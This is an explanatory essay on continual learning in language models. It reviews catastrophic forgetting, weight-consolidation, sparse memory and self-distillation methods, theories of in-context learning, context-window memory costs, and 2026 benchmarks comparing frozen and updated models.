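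In the café, the old bill had one coffee and three cakes, so the importances are 1² = 1 and 3² = 9. With a small λ, training on the new bill now changes mainly the coffee weight, and ends with weights of about 3.43 for coffee and 3.14 for cake. The prediction for the old bill is $12.84 instead of $15, so the method prevents a little under half of the damage. It can't find the true prices because it treats each weight separately, and so can't record that a lower cake price would make up for a higher coffee price.

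Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task, and on sets of ten Atari video games. They scored each game from 0 to 1, where 1 meant human level or better. An agent without the method never reached a total score of 1 out of a possible 10, because it forgot each game as it learned the next. An agent with the method learned several games, but it also had a replay memory for recent play and a few weights reserved for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and again found much less forgetting, along with slightly slower learning of new tasks. Both studies used networks far smaller than a language model.

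A developer can also leave most of the weights alone. LoRA does this by training a small set of added weights, but Lin and colleagues point out that this limits how much the model can learn. They instead replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model consults only a few for each token. When a new fact arrives, the program scores each slot by how much the new text uses it, multiplied by this factor:

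log[(number of background batches + 1)/(number of those batches that use the slot + 1)]

The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary text. A slot that all 1,000 batches use gets a factor of log(1,001/1,001) = 0, so its score is zero however much the new fact relies on it. That slot probably does a general job, such as handling grammar. A slot that only nine batches use gets a factor of about 4.6. The program then trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else unchanged.

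Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a different set of questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. They used a different optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into steps) for the sparse method because each method did best that way, but they report that the sparse method also forgot less when all three used the same one. Their model had a memory layer from the start of pretraining. Existing language models don't have one, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to pretrained models and also reports minimal forgetting.

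### Learning from its own answers

Self-distillation trains a model to do without an example what it can already do with one in its context window. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, is given a question and a worked answer, while the other, the student, is given only the question. The student writes its own response, and at each token the training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. On a set of tasks that involved choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% without the worked answer and 100% with it, so the teacher's probabilities were a useful target for the student.

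This reduces forgetting because the teacher is still the same model and mostly writes as the student would. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the student copy someone else's text word for word, which changes its behavior more than the task requires. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the teacher's probabilities differed from the original model's about half as much as those of a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming tasks and also reports little forgetting.

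A model with 7 billion weights learned three skills in a row this way and kept the earlier ones. The method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was larger with a 14-billion-weight model, but a 3-billion-weight model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, presumably because it was a poor teacher. The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

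Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) tested these claims in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* with 1,200 training runs on models of 3 and 7 billion weights. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning usually learned more and forgot more. The most informative tasks contradicted what the model already knew, for example by using base nine for arithmetic without telling the model. On these tasks, the student model learned much less from training on its own answers than from training on the teacher's. A model that keeps learning while in use will sometimes have to replace something it has learned firmly, and a method that works by keeping the model close to its earlier behavior may be weakest in those cases.

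Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use. Some versions train part of the network to predict each next token of the text the model is reading, so the weights store information that would otherwise take up space in the context window. Google's Titans design has a small memory module that updates its weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen, as Transformer explains. As with In-place TTT, what the module learns lasts only if the system keeps the changes when the text ends.

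In other work, the model helps run its own training. SEAL has a model write training examples from new material, then fine-tunes it on them. Liu and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model edited its own weights directly. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, follows the brain in making some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly, so that new information need not immediately disturb old knowledge.

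The sizes of the models matter when judging how far these results might carry over to the leading systems:

| Method | Largest model tested in the work above | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 10 billion weights | Needs a sample of the old data |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Small networks for digits and video games | Treats each weight separately |
| Sparse memory | 1.3 billion weights | Needs special memory layers |
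| Self-distillation | 14 billion weights | Extra computation, and a model good enough to teach |
| Direct self-editing | 27 billion weights | Edits did not build on one another |

### Whether the fault is fixable

An experiment by Dohare and colleagues shows that Voss's claim that backpropagation "inherently requires batch training" is wrong in practice as well as in theory. They showed a network 60,000 images of digits one at a time, once each, and updated the weights after every image. They repeated this for up to 800 rounds, scrambling the pixels in a new way each time. The network learned, and at first it improved from one round to the next. It later lost plasticity, but so did the networks that trained in batches.

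Lin and colleagues' trivia experiment did use batches, but each batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact. Backpropagation can therefore teach a language model one fact at a time, provided that something writes the paraphrases. Voss could more defensibly say that networks learn best from large, *varied* batches. The café network learned the true prices only when each step included both bills, and replay works for the same reason.

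He concludes more broadly that the faults of language models do "not seem to be fixable". His argument about learning rests on his objections to the usual workarounds and to fine-tuning, but these objections don't show that a network can't learn new things without losing old ones.

To show that, he would need a reason why no setting of the weights could serve both purposes. Sometimes there is one, since no network can give two different answers to the same question in the same context, or store an unlimited number of facts in a fixed number of weights. But people have the same limits. They must give up an old belief to adopt a contrary one, and their brains are finite. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that when the old and new tasks are compatible, large networks have so many equally good settings that one suited to the new task probably lies near the one learned for the old task. This makes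 a repair plausible, but doesn't guarantee that training will find such a setting.

Commercial language models are evidence against the strong version of Voss's claim, because they can still write French and do algebra after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some damage does occur, but Hou and colleagues note that OpenAI limited it in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by mixing pretraining data into the later training. So engineers can keep training a large finished network without ruining it, at least when they choose the data, watch for lost abilities and can discard a bad result.

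Limiting this damage takes money and supervision. Retraining from scratch on old and new data together avoids forgetting altogether, but it costs far too much to do after every conversation. A single update using replay or self-distillation is cheaper, and may be affordable weekly or nightly.

The published experiments give reasonable grounds to expect progress, but they don't yet show that a leading model could take thousands of small updates in succession, from the messy experience of ordinary work, with nobody checking each one. Three skills in a row and 1,000 trivia facts are far less than a model would have to learn in a year in an accounts department. Some people in the industry are confident. Transformer quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had "some evidence" that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, and reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying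 solution in 2026. Both work for Anthropic, which would benefit if they were right, but they may also know of unpublished results.

### Why companies keep the weights fixed

Even if training caused no forgetting, developers would still have reasons to freeze their models. One is that a personal version for each user would be hard to store and run. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so separate copies for a million users would need 54 million gigabytes. A server also couldn't use one copy of the model to answer many people at once. LoRA makes this much more manageable, since an adapter needs only about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. Google already lets business customers tune its Gemini models this way, but the customer has to supply the data and start the training, so the model isn't learning from use.

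Alternatively, everyone could share one model that learns from all of them, but this creates a privacy problem. If a lawyer discusses a client's divorce with it, the details might appear in an answer to a stranger. Removing them on request would be harder than deleting a note from a file, because the company can't easily find and remove one fact from billions of weights.

A shared model would also be open to sabotage. Transformer points out that if every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training eventually. A company could filter what the model learns from, but it would have to decide which of millions of corrections were honest and accurate. A user who tells the model that a tax rule has changed may be right, mistaken or trying to deceive other users.

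A company that tests a model for safety in March and lets it learn until June is no longer running the model it tested, so the results may no longer hold. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark in which training on a series of new tasks weakened models' safety training as well as their general abilities. The company could repeat the tests after each update, but thorough tests take time, and a model that learned continuously would change again before they were finished. The company could also limit what the updates can change, but this would limit what the model can learn.

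None of these difficulties is specific to transformers. Any system that learned from many customers at once, including Voss's own architecture, would face the same questions about privacy, sabotage and testing. Language models are therefore frozen today partly for commercial and safety reasons, and the fact that they are frozen doesn't by itself show what the technology can do.

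## Whether in-context learning can take the place of lasting change

Fixed weights would be much less of a limitation if a model could learn everything it needed from its context window. The case for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system's intelligence depends on what it can do, whatever its inner workings. This is the functional criterion.
2. A system has learned something when experience makes it better at a task.
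3. Language models with frozen weights get better at tasks when their context contains examples, instructions or corrections.
4. These models can therefore meet the learning requirement in a test of general intelligence.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, come closest to defending all of this. They call in-context learning "an especially meaningful meta-task" because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task someone can describe. They distinguish two kinds of criticism. A prescriptive critic says an AGI must work in a certain way as well as pass a test. They reject this because they think passing should be enough, and if it isn't, someone should improve the test. An empirical critic says a method won't succeed, which a system using that method can disprove by passing the test. Voss's requirement that the core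 model must change is a prescriptive criticism.

But a critic can use the same functional criterion to ask for a harder test, such as teaching a model something on Monday and asking about it on Friday, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. This test still judges the model only by what it can do, so the criterion is compatible with requiring a model to remember things, wherever it stores them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't discuss whether a model must retain anything after a conversation ends.

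Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson, who wrote about their article for the university, they list "instant learning" among the demands that go beyond what we ask of individual people. That is fair, since a new accountant needs time to learn a firm's habits, but we do expect her to remember the next day what she has learned.

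In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dario Amodei said he did not believe "we're basically at AGI". He said in-context learning is like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He thinks broad training and in-context learning may be enough to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, and will at least get most of the way there. His best example is programming, where a new engineer might spend six months getting to know a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context and start work.

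Patel objected that code is an unusually complete written record, which few other jobs may have. Earlier in the interview, he had asked when a model could pick up what his video editors learn in their first six months. Amodei said that a capable enough model could study Patel's past edits, read what viewers say and question his staff. This would probably recover much of what an editor learns, but the model would have to repeat the research in every session unless it had somewhere to keep the results. Patel then complained that models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, and can't improve with his feedback over time as a human employee would. Amodei didn't answer the complaint about clips, and instead said of coding agents that unfamiliarity with a company's code is not high on the list of complaints he sees.

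### How text in the window changes the answer

Transformers use earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products (the dot product). It then mixes the values together, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better:

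output = the sum, over tokens *j*, of *a*(*j*) × *v*(*j*)

*a*(*j*) = exp[*q* · *k*(*j*)/√*d*] / the sum of the same expression over all the tokens

Here *q* is the query, *k*(*j*) and *v*(*j*) are the key and value of token *j*, and *d* is the length of the lists. The weights that produce the queries, keys and values stay fixed, but the mixture depends on the text.

Researchers still disagree about how in-context learning works. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) reviews several accounts, including one based on induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Suppose a conversation includes "Brannigan pays late". One attention head adds information to the token "pays" that "Brannigan" came before it. When the name comes up again, an induction head in a later layer finds that token and raises the probability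 of "pays". This works even if the name is new to the model, because the head only has to match it to its earlier occurrence.

Copying can't explain everything. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern roughly as linear regression would. One explanation is that attention can imitate training. The café network shows how. Start its two weights at zero and take one step on both bills together, adding up their losses, with a learning rate of 0.1. The first bill was $10 for one coffee and three cakes, and the second was $10 for two coffees and one cake. The weights become:

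coffee: 0.1 × [(10 × 1) + (10 × 2)] = 3

cake: 0.1 × [(10 × 3) + (10 × 1)] = 4

The network would now charge $7 for one coffee and one cake, which is close to the true price of $6. Attention can give the same answer without any training step. Let the new order be the query, the items on each old bill a key, and the old total its value. The dot products are (1 × 1) + (3 × 1) = 4 for the first bill and (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 3 for the second, so the prediction is:

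0.1 × [(4 × 10) + (3 × 10)] = $7

The two methods agree because they do the same arithmetic in a different order. If *x*(*i*) is the list of items on bill *i*, *y*(*i*) its total and *x* the new order, then:

[η × the sum of *y*(*i*) × *x*(*i*)] · *x* = η × the sum of *y*(*i*) × [*x*(*i*) · *x*]

The left side trains and then predicts, while the right side compares the new order with each old bill. More layers could carry out more training steps. The match is exact only for a simplified form of attention that skips the exponential and the division, so it shows what a transformer could do, not necessarily what a trained language model does.

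*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as an implicit change to the weights. For example, a weight of 3 multiplies an input of 2 to give an output of 6. If the context raises the input to 2.5, the output becomes 7.5, the same as if the input had stayed at 2 and the weight had risen to 3.75. Whether the weights change therefore depends partly on how the computation is described, but this implicit change lasts only as long as the context does.

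Another account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model starts with some degree of belief in each task it might be facing, and updates as it reads the examples:

P(task | examples) is proportional to P(task) × P(examples | task)

Suppose a model must label reviews, but the labels have been swapped so that "positive" means a bad review. After training, the model assigns a 99% probability to the labels having their usual meaning and 1% to their being swapped. Suppose also that 95% of labels are correct under whichever meaning is in use. Each example with a swapped label then multiplies the odds of a swap by 19, so the probability the model assigns to a swap rises to 16% after one example, 78% after two and 99% after three.

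*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports tests with swapped labels on eight text datasets. Models frequently switched between using the labels' memorized meanings and following the rule in the examples. On IMDB film reviews, small models consistently used the memorized meanings, while large ones often followed the examples.

The Bayesian account also suggests a limit. If the model starts by giving a task zero probability, no number of examples will help, because multiplying zero by the evidence still gives zero. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves under mild assumptions that a frozen model can learn tasks efficiently in context if its pretraining data was a mixture of such tasks. It concludes that the model is identifying the task more than learning it. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian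 and Hasan, 2025) finds that pretraining distributions with a heavy tail of unusual cases help a model choose the right task when conditions change, but harm generalisation, especially from few examples. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) concludes that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

### The same facts in context and in the weights

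Voss says that a model can't reliably use material in its context because the material isn't properly integrated. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. In one condition, they put documents containing invented facts in the context window of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the same documents, usually for 200 to 1,000 steps, and then asked the questions without the documents in context. On the simpler datasets, they confirmed that the model did about as well as chance without either the documents or the fine-tuning.

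One dataset described fictional celebrities in 3,600 short examples. A typical fact was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The test reversed this by giving the description and asking for the name, with three wrong names as alternatives. The model got nearly everything right with the documents in context, but almost nothing right after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed a description during training, and the correct names had only come before their descriptions.

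The other tests also favored context, but by different margins:

| Material | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | The reverse, that glon are less dangerous than femp | Context somewhat better |
| 69 syllogisms in nonsense words | The conclusion that follows from two statements | Context much better |
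| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones | Reversals and chains of inference | Context moderately better |
| The same articles | Facts about a category when the articles gave only its parent category | Hard for both, context barely better |

Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods. They had a model draw inferences from the documents in its context, added those inferences to the training data, and fine-tuned on the result. This did much better than ordinary fine-tuning and in many cases better than context alone.

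The experiment is good evidence against Voss's claim about integration, since the model connected facts better when they were in its context than when ordinary training had put them in its weights. It does not test whether learning lasts. The main results come from one model, now well out of date. With the largest datasets, the model's context held only a random eighth of the documents, partly because the model did worse with longer contexts.

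### How well it generalises

The most thorough criticism is *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), which tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on nine artificial tasks. The tasks included deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a list of moves leads through a maze. The models saw up to 100 labelled examples, then answered 1,000 questions from each of five test sets. One set resembled the examples, and the other four were progressively less like them. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the entries, so a model that had learned a task could be expected to score at most 95%.

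The models usually did best with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful that people often associate with in-context learning. With that many examples, the instructions hardly mattered. Replacing them with random words made little difference to the scores. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks that seem similar, and conventional machine-learning methods sometimes did better:

| Task | Average of the models at their best | Best conventional method |
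|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Decide whether the number of zeros is even | 80% | 95% |
| Check a series of operations on a stack of symbols | 73% | 72% |
| Decide whether one string is another reversed | 61% | 72% |
| Check a route through a maze | 63% | Not tested |
| Work out a vending machine's final balance | 16% | Not tested |

Accuracy fell as the questions became less like the examples. The decline was slight on average and largest when the models wrote out their reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but is not a robust way to learn.

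De Wynter's standard is strict because it requires a learner to succeed when the examples and the test questions come from different sources. The usual theory of learning assumes that they come from the same source, whatever it is. Conventional methods, which undoubtedly learn, also got worse when the sources differed, on every task except counting zeros. Those methods had 2,000 training examples, at least twenty times as many as the language models had. The study left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but remain brittle and inconsistent. It does show that a model can follow regularities in its examples without inferring the rule behind them, which is a risk for anyone relying on a model to learn a job from a few cases.

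### A fixed rule can keep learning

Some critics seem to think that a frozen system can't learn as a matter of logic. To see why this is wrong, take any learner that updates itself by a definite procedure. Write *s*(*t*) for its state after *t* experiences, *x*(*t*) for the latest experience, *u* for the rule that updates the state, and *g* for the rule that chooses the output *y*(*t*). Then:

*s*(*t*) = *u*[*s*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*)]

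*y*(*t*) = *g*[*s*(*t*)]

Substituting the first equation into itself gives the state after three experiences:

*s*(3) = *u*(*u*(*u*(*s*(0), *x*(1)), *x*(2)), *x*(3))

The starting state and both rules were fixed before the learner had any experience, so the only things that can vary on the right are the experiences. The same is true after any number of them, so there is a single fixed function *F* such that:

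*y*(*t*) = *F*[*x*(1), *x*(2), ..., *x*(*t*)]

Any random numbers the learner uses can count as part of the input. Every learner that changes its weights therefore has a frozen twin, which never changes but receives the whole history each time and gives the same answers. The café network's twin would keep a list of bills and rerun the training calculation whenever someone placed an order. Conversely, a frozen language model is a learner whose state is the conversation so far and whose update rule is to add the latest message.

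The twins behave differently only when memory or computation runs out. The frozen one has to store and process the whole history, while the other can discard each experience after updating its state. The derivation doesn't show that any actual language model computes the right *F*. Pretraining would have to find *F*, and the model would have to be able to compute it.

Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI shows what a fixed procedure could achieve without those limits. It considers every program that might be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that don't fit its history. It gives shorter programs more weight, as Legg and Hutter's measure does with simpler environments, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

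Its predictions nonetheless keep improving. Suppose the same method has to predict an endless series of zeros and ones that some computable rule generates, perhaps with an element of chance. At each step, compare its probability for a one with the true probability, and square the difference. The expected sum of these squares over the whole endless series is at most:

*K* × (ln 2)/2

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule. For a rule of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. A sum over infinitely many steps can stay below 347 only if the errors shrink towards zero, so a system that never changes its own rule can learn any such pattern to any desired accuracy. This result is about prediction, and AIXI can still choose badly if it never tries the actions that would teach it something. Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs unlimited memory and computation.

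### Six months of work in a context window

Real models have limited windows, so it is worth asking how much text a job involves. The figures below are rough assumptions about an eight-hour day in an office:

| Activity | Hours a day | Words an hour | Words a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3 | 14,400 | 43,200 |
| Talking and listening | 2 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Writing and other work | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
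| Total | 8 | | 64,200 |

Over 125 working days this comes to about 8 million words, or about 10.7 million tokens at four tokens for every three words. An image of the screen every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens each, would add 360 million tokens. In the interview, Patel gave figures of 10 million or 100 million tokens for six months.

Amodei spoke of windows of a million tokens, which he compared to days or weeks of human reading. On the assumptions above, a million tokens would hold the words from about 12 working days, and six months would need a window nearly eleven times as long. By Patel's account, windows grew by more than that between 2020 and 2023, from 2,000 tokens to 128,000, a 64-fold increase, but then stayed in roughly the same range for about two years.

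Memory is one obstacle. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of all the earlier text for every new token, the software stores them in a cache, which takes up:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from 2025, has 94 layers, 4 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. The cache holds both keys and values, so at two bytes per number, each token needs 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, compresses the keys and values into 576 numbers per layer, so with 61 layers each token needs only 70,272 bytes.

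| Text in the cache | Qwen3-235B-A22B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 25 gigabytes | 9 gigabytes |
| 1 million tokens | 193 gigabytes | 70 gigabytes |
| 10.7 million tokens | 2,060 gigabytes | 752 gigabytes |

Neither model had a window of a million tokens when it came out, so the last two rows show only what the cache would require. Qwen's weights take up about 470 gigabytes at the same precision, and one copy serves every user. The cache for six months of work would be more than four times as large and would serve only one worker. Computation grows even faster than the cache, because in ordinary attention, reading ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons between tokens, although some newer designs skip most of them.

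Amodei calls all this an engineering problem, and the difference between the two models supports him, since a better design cut the cache by almost two-thirds. But a model also has to use a long context well. Patel says people notice models getting worse at much longer lengths, and Lampinen and colleagues saw interference too. Amodei blames training on shorter contexts, though he gave no measurements. If he is right, training on longer ones would help, but it costs more.

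Patel doubts that a bigger cache is the right goal. He argues that people compress their experience when they learn, and that this helps them generalise. A model's near-perfect recall of its context is more like the memory of the rare people who can recite tables of random numbers years later. But Lampinen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning, which puts the facts into the weights, led to worse generalisation than leaving them in context. Working out the implications of the facts first and then training on them helped. Patel may be right about compression, but it seems to need more than putting text into the weights.

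### Whether learning that ends with the session is learning

Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that "in-context learning" is a misnomer if learning requires a permanent change to the system. On this view, a language model adapts temporarily by using patterns from its training data, and doesn't learn the task.

The point about training data is only partly right. Lampinen and colleagues used invented facts, and de Wynter used arbitrary symbols, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data. The models' general ability to draw inferences did come from training, but a law student also relies on the English and logic she learned at school.

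The ordinary use of "learning" is less strict about permanence than Erden's. If a woman with severe amnesia is taught a card game, plays it well all evening and has no idea of the rules the next morning, most people would say that she learned the game and then forgot it. *Nested Learning* (2025) similarly uses "in-context learning" for any model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, without specifying how long the result must last.

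However, calling it learning doesn't help her play the next day. A model that starts each session afresh can't do a job that requires remembering last month's decisions unless it has notes or some other record of them. Erden's objection is therefore weak as a point about the word "learning", but strong against the claim that in-context learning could replace lasting learning while sessions remain short. The objection would no longer apply if a session were long enough to cover the whole job.

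### Whether an imitator can become a learner

Another objection would apply even if context windows were unlimited. On this view, a model can keep track of information in its context but can't keep building up new knowledge there indefinitely, the way a person does over a twenty-year career, because pretraining teaches it to imitate text.

The argument is easier to follow with a learner simpler than a person, such as a deep Q-network, a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error, changing its weights as it goes. Suppose someone records its moves over a million updates, from random play to expert play, trains a transformer to predict each next move, and then freezes the transformer. An ideal predictor like the one in AIXI would eventually infer the whole learning procedure, because its hypotheses include every possible program. A transformer is limited to what its own layers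 can compute. It may copy beginner and expert play quite well, but to copy the improvement it would have to reproduce, in its temporary calculations, all the effects of a million updates to the Q-network's weights.

Some critics argue that a language model might imitate someone who has spent a month studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not her growth over years as she created a field that nobody had written about. They expect that a model given a textbook on a radically new science in its context would fail to understand, criticise or extend the science. They also argue that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

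One reply, based on the Bayesian account, is that if weight training and in-context learning both approximate the same kind of inference, it isn't obvious why only one of them should be open-ended. The critics answer that the right hypothesis lies far outside what the frozen model can represent, so it is like a task with a starting probability of zero.

That answer is too strong in principle. As de Wynter notes, theorists have shown that a transformer can carry out any computation under certain assumptions, including unlimited resources. In theory, a transformer could imitate the Q-network by writing down all the network's weights after every update. But the 2015 version of the Q-network had about 1.7 million weights, so a million updates would take about 1.7 trillion numbers, far too many for any context window. So the critics are right that this would be hopeless in practice, and the obstacle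 is again memory and computation.

A better reply is that a model can learn well without copying how another system learns. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success whether or not it resembles anything a person did. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a frozen model can already work out a good deal about unfamiliar environments while acting in them.

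Some defenders of in-context learning propose a loop in which a model learns something in context, a program trains the weights on the result, and the cycle repeats. Critics don't deny that this could work, but they say the training program would be doing the lasting learning, so the loop wouldn't show that context alone is enough.

It is also unclear whether the prediction about the textbook concerns continual learning. A system that spent twenty years mastering a science would still understand it after someone froze the system. So if today's frozen models can't understand new ideas, the reason must be something other than being frozen, such as how their developers trained them.

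Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a theory invented after its training and asking it to find errors and prove new results. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar on a very small scale. They made up a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, showed the model some combinations of the procedure's rules, and tested the model on other combinations. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples. But a few rules are much less to learn than a new science, so the critics could accept this result and still expect a model to fail with the textbook.

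## How frozen and updated systems compare when tested on learning over time

A frozen model whose context window can't hold a whole job needs somewhere else to keep what it learns. The usual solution is external memory, a store of text the model can read and write. In 2026 several groups tested external memory by giving models long series of related tasks, and one group also tested models whose weights changed during the tasks.

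### From a correction on Monday to its use on Friday

Many external memories work by retrieval. The software saves notes or old conversations and turns each into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new request comes in, the software converts that too and fetches the saved texts that match it best. A common measure of the match between two lists, *a* and *b*, is:

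similarity = (*a* · *b*)/(|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in *a*. The similarity is 1 when the lists are exactly proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

When the memory is small, the software can paste all the notes into the context at the start of each session instead of searching them. Other systems update the standing instructions that come before every task. After a task, a model reviews what went wrong and edits the instructions.

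Suppose that on Monday a shop manager, Priya, tells a model with a searchable memory that refunds over $200 now need her approval. On Friday, a customer writes that her $350 lamp arrived smashed and she wants her money back.

| Day | What should happen | How the rule can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The model saves the rule | It saves nothing, or leaves out the $200 |
| Midweek | The note survives as the model adds others | The model tidies its notes and merges this one with an older note about paying refunds quickly |
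| Friday, before the reply | The software finds the note | The customer never used the word "refund", so the search returns notes about lamps and deliveries |
| Friday, in the reply | The model asks Priya | The model has the note in its context but pays anyway |

If each step works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the rule gets applied in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases.

The model may also apply the rule too widely, for example by asking Priya to approve every discount code. *The Memory Trap* (2026) loaded models' notes about a user into later sessions and reports that agents overgeneralise from harmless interactions. The midweek step is risky too. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes that a model writes from all its experience at once with notes that it revises batch by batch, and reports that repeated revision makes useful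 notes faulty.

Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that freezing a model's weights moves the conflict between old and new knowledge to the memory, where old and new experiences compete for a limited context window. If a search of the memory misses a stored note, the model can't use it, just as it can't use a fact it has forgotten.

### Eight methods on one small model

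*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, is the most direct comparison of frozen and updated models. It tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

| Method | What changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Instructions | A model reviews its results, tries out edits and keeps the ones that score best |
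| ACE | A playbook of advice | A model adds, keeps or drops entries |
| SFT | All the weights | Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers |
| SDFT | All the weights | Self-distillation, with the model's previous version as the teacher |
| GRPO | All the weights | Reinforcement learning that favours the better answers in a group of attempts |
| SDPO | All the weights | Training on pairs of better and worse answers that the previous version wrote |
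| Cartridges | A small add-on | A new add-on for each stage, while the model itself stays frozen |
| In-place TTT | Some of the weights | Temporary changes for each input |

The researchers then changed the model's environment in four ways. In one test, the model moved between unrelated fields, using 500 examples of each to learn to choose software tools, then answer questions about company finances, then answer questions about biology. GEPA raised the model's finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was lost during the biology stage. ACE had similar results. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. With Cartridges and In-place TTT, the model forgot less than with the prompt methods but didn't improve steadily.

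Keeping separate instructions for finance and biology could remedy GEPA's loss, but only if the system can tell which set a new question needs. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) studies mixed streams of tasks in which nobody tells the system this.

The test on changed facts used four copies of Wikipedia, made between November 2025 and February 2026. At each update, the methods received 500 facts that had changed since the previous copy, or the articles containing them. The researchers also asked about facts that had stayed the same throughout. They scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

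GEPA did best on the changed facts, rising from 0.18 after the first update to 0.24 after the third, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 over the same period. The optimiser rewarded correct answers about changed facts but had no data on stable ones, so it couldn't penalise errors on them. SDFT, the best method in the previous test, did worse, with its score on stable facts falling from about 0.30 to about 0.15. According to the paper, SDFT blended the new facts with the model's earlier knowledge and corrupted facts that hadn't changed. GRPO updated the model's knowledge without this trade-off, but its scores on changed facts averaged only 1.6 points above the untrained model's.

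All of these scores are low, even though GEPA could write the new facts directly into its instructions. None of the eight methods was an ordinary searchable memory, the obvious choice for looking up a fact on Wikipedia, so the test provides little evidence of how well a frozen model with good retrieval would do.

In the test of slow change, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020. Before training, it was right about half the time. With SDFT, its accuracy on years it hadn't reached yet rose to about 62%, while with GEPA, ACE and GRPO it fell. GRPO's accuracy probably fell because share prices are noisy, so it often rewarded bad reasoning that happened to give the right answer. The 62% is tentative, because by the end of the series at most one future year was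 left to predict.

The fourth test used a copy of Gmail in which the model's actions changed what it had to do next. In a three-step chain, for example, the model might create a label, rename it, and apply it to an email. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model failed every chain longer than one step until the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger agent's successful attempts. It then completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. Changing the weights can therefore help a great deal, although here the model learned by copying the stronger agent rather than from its own work.

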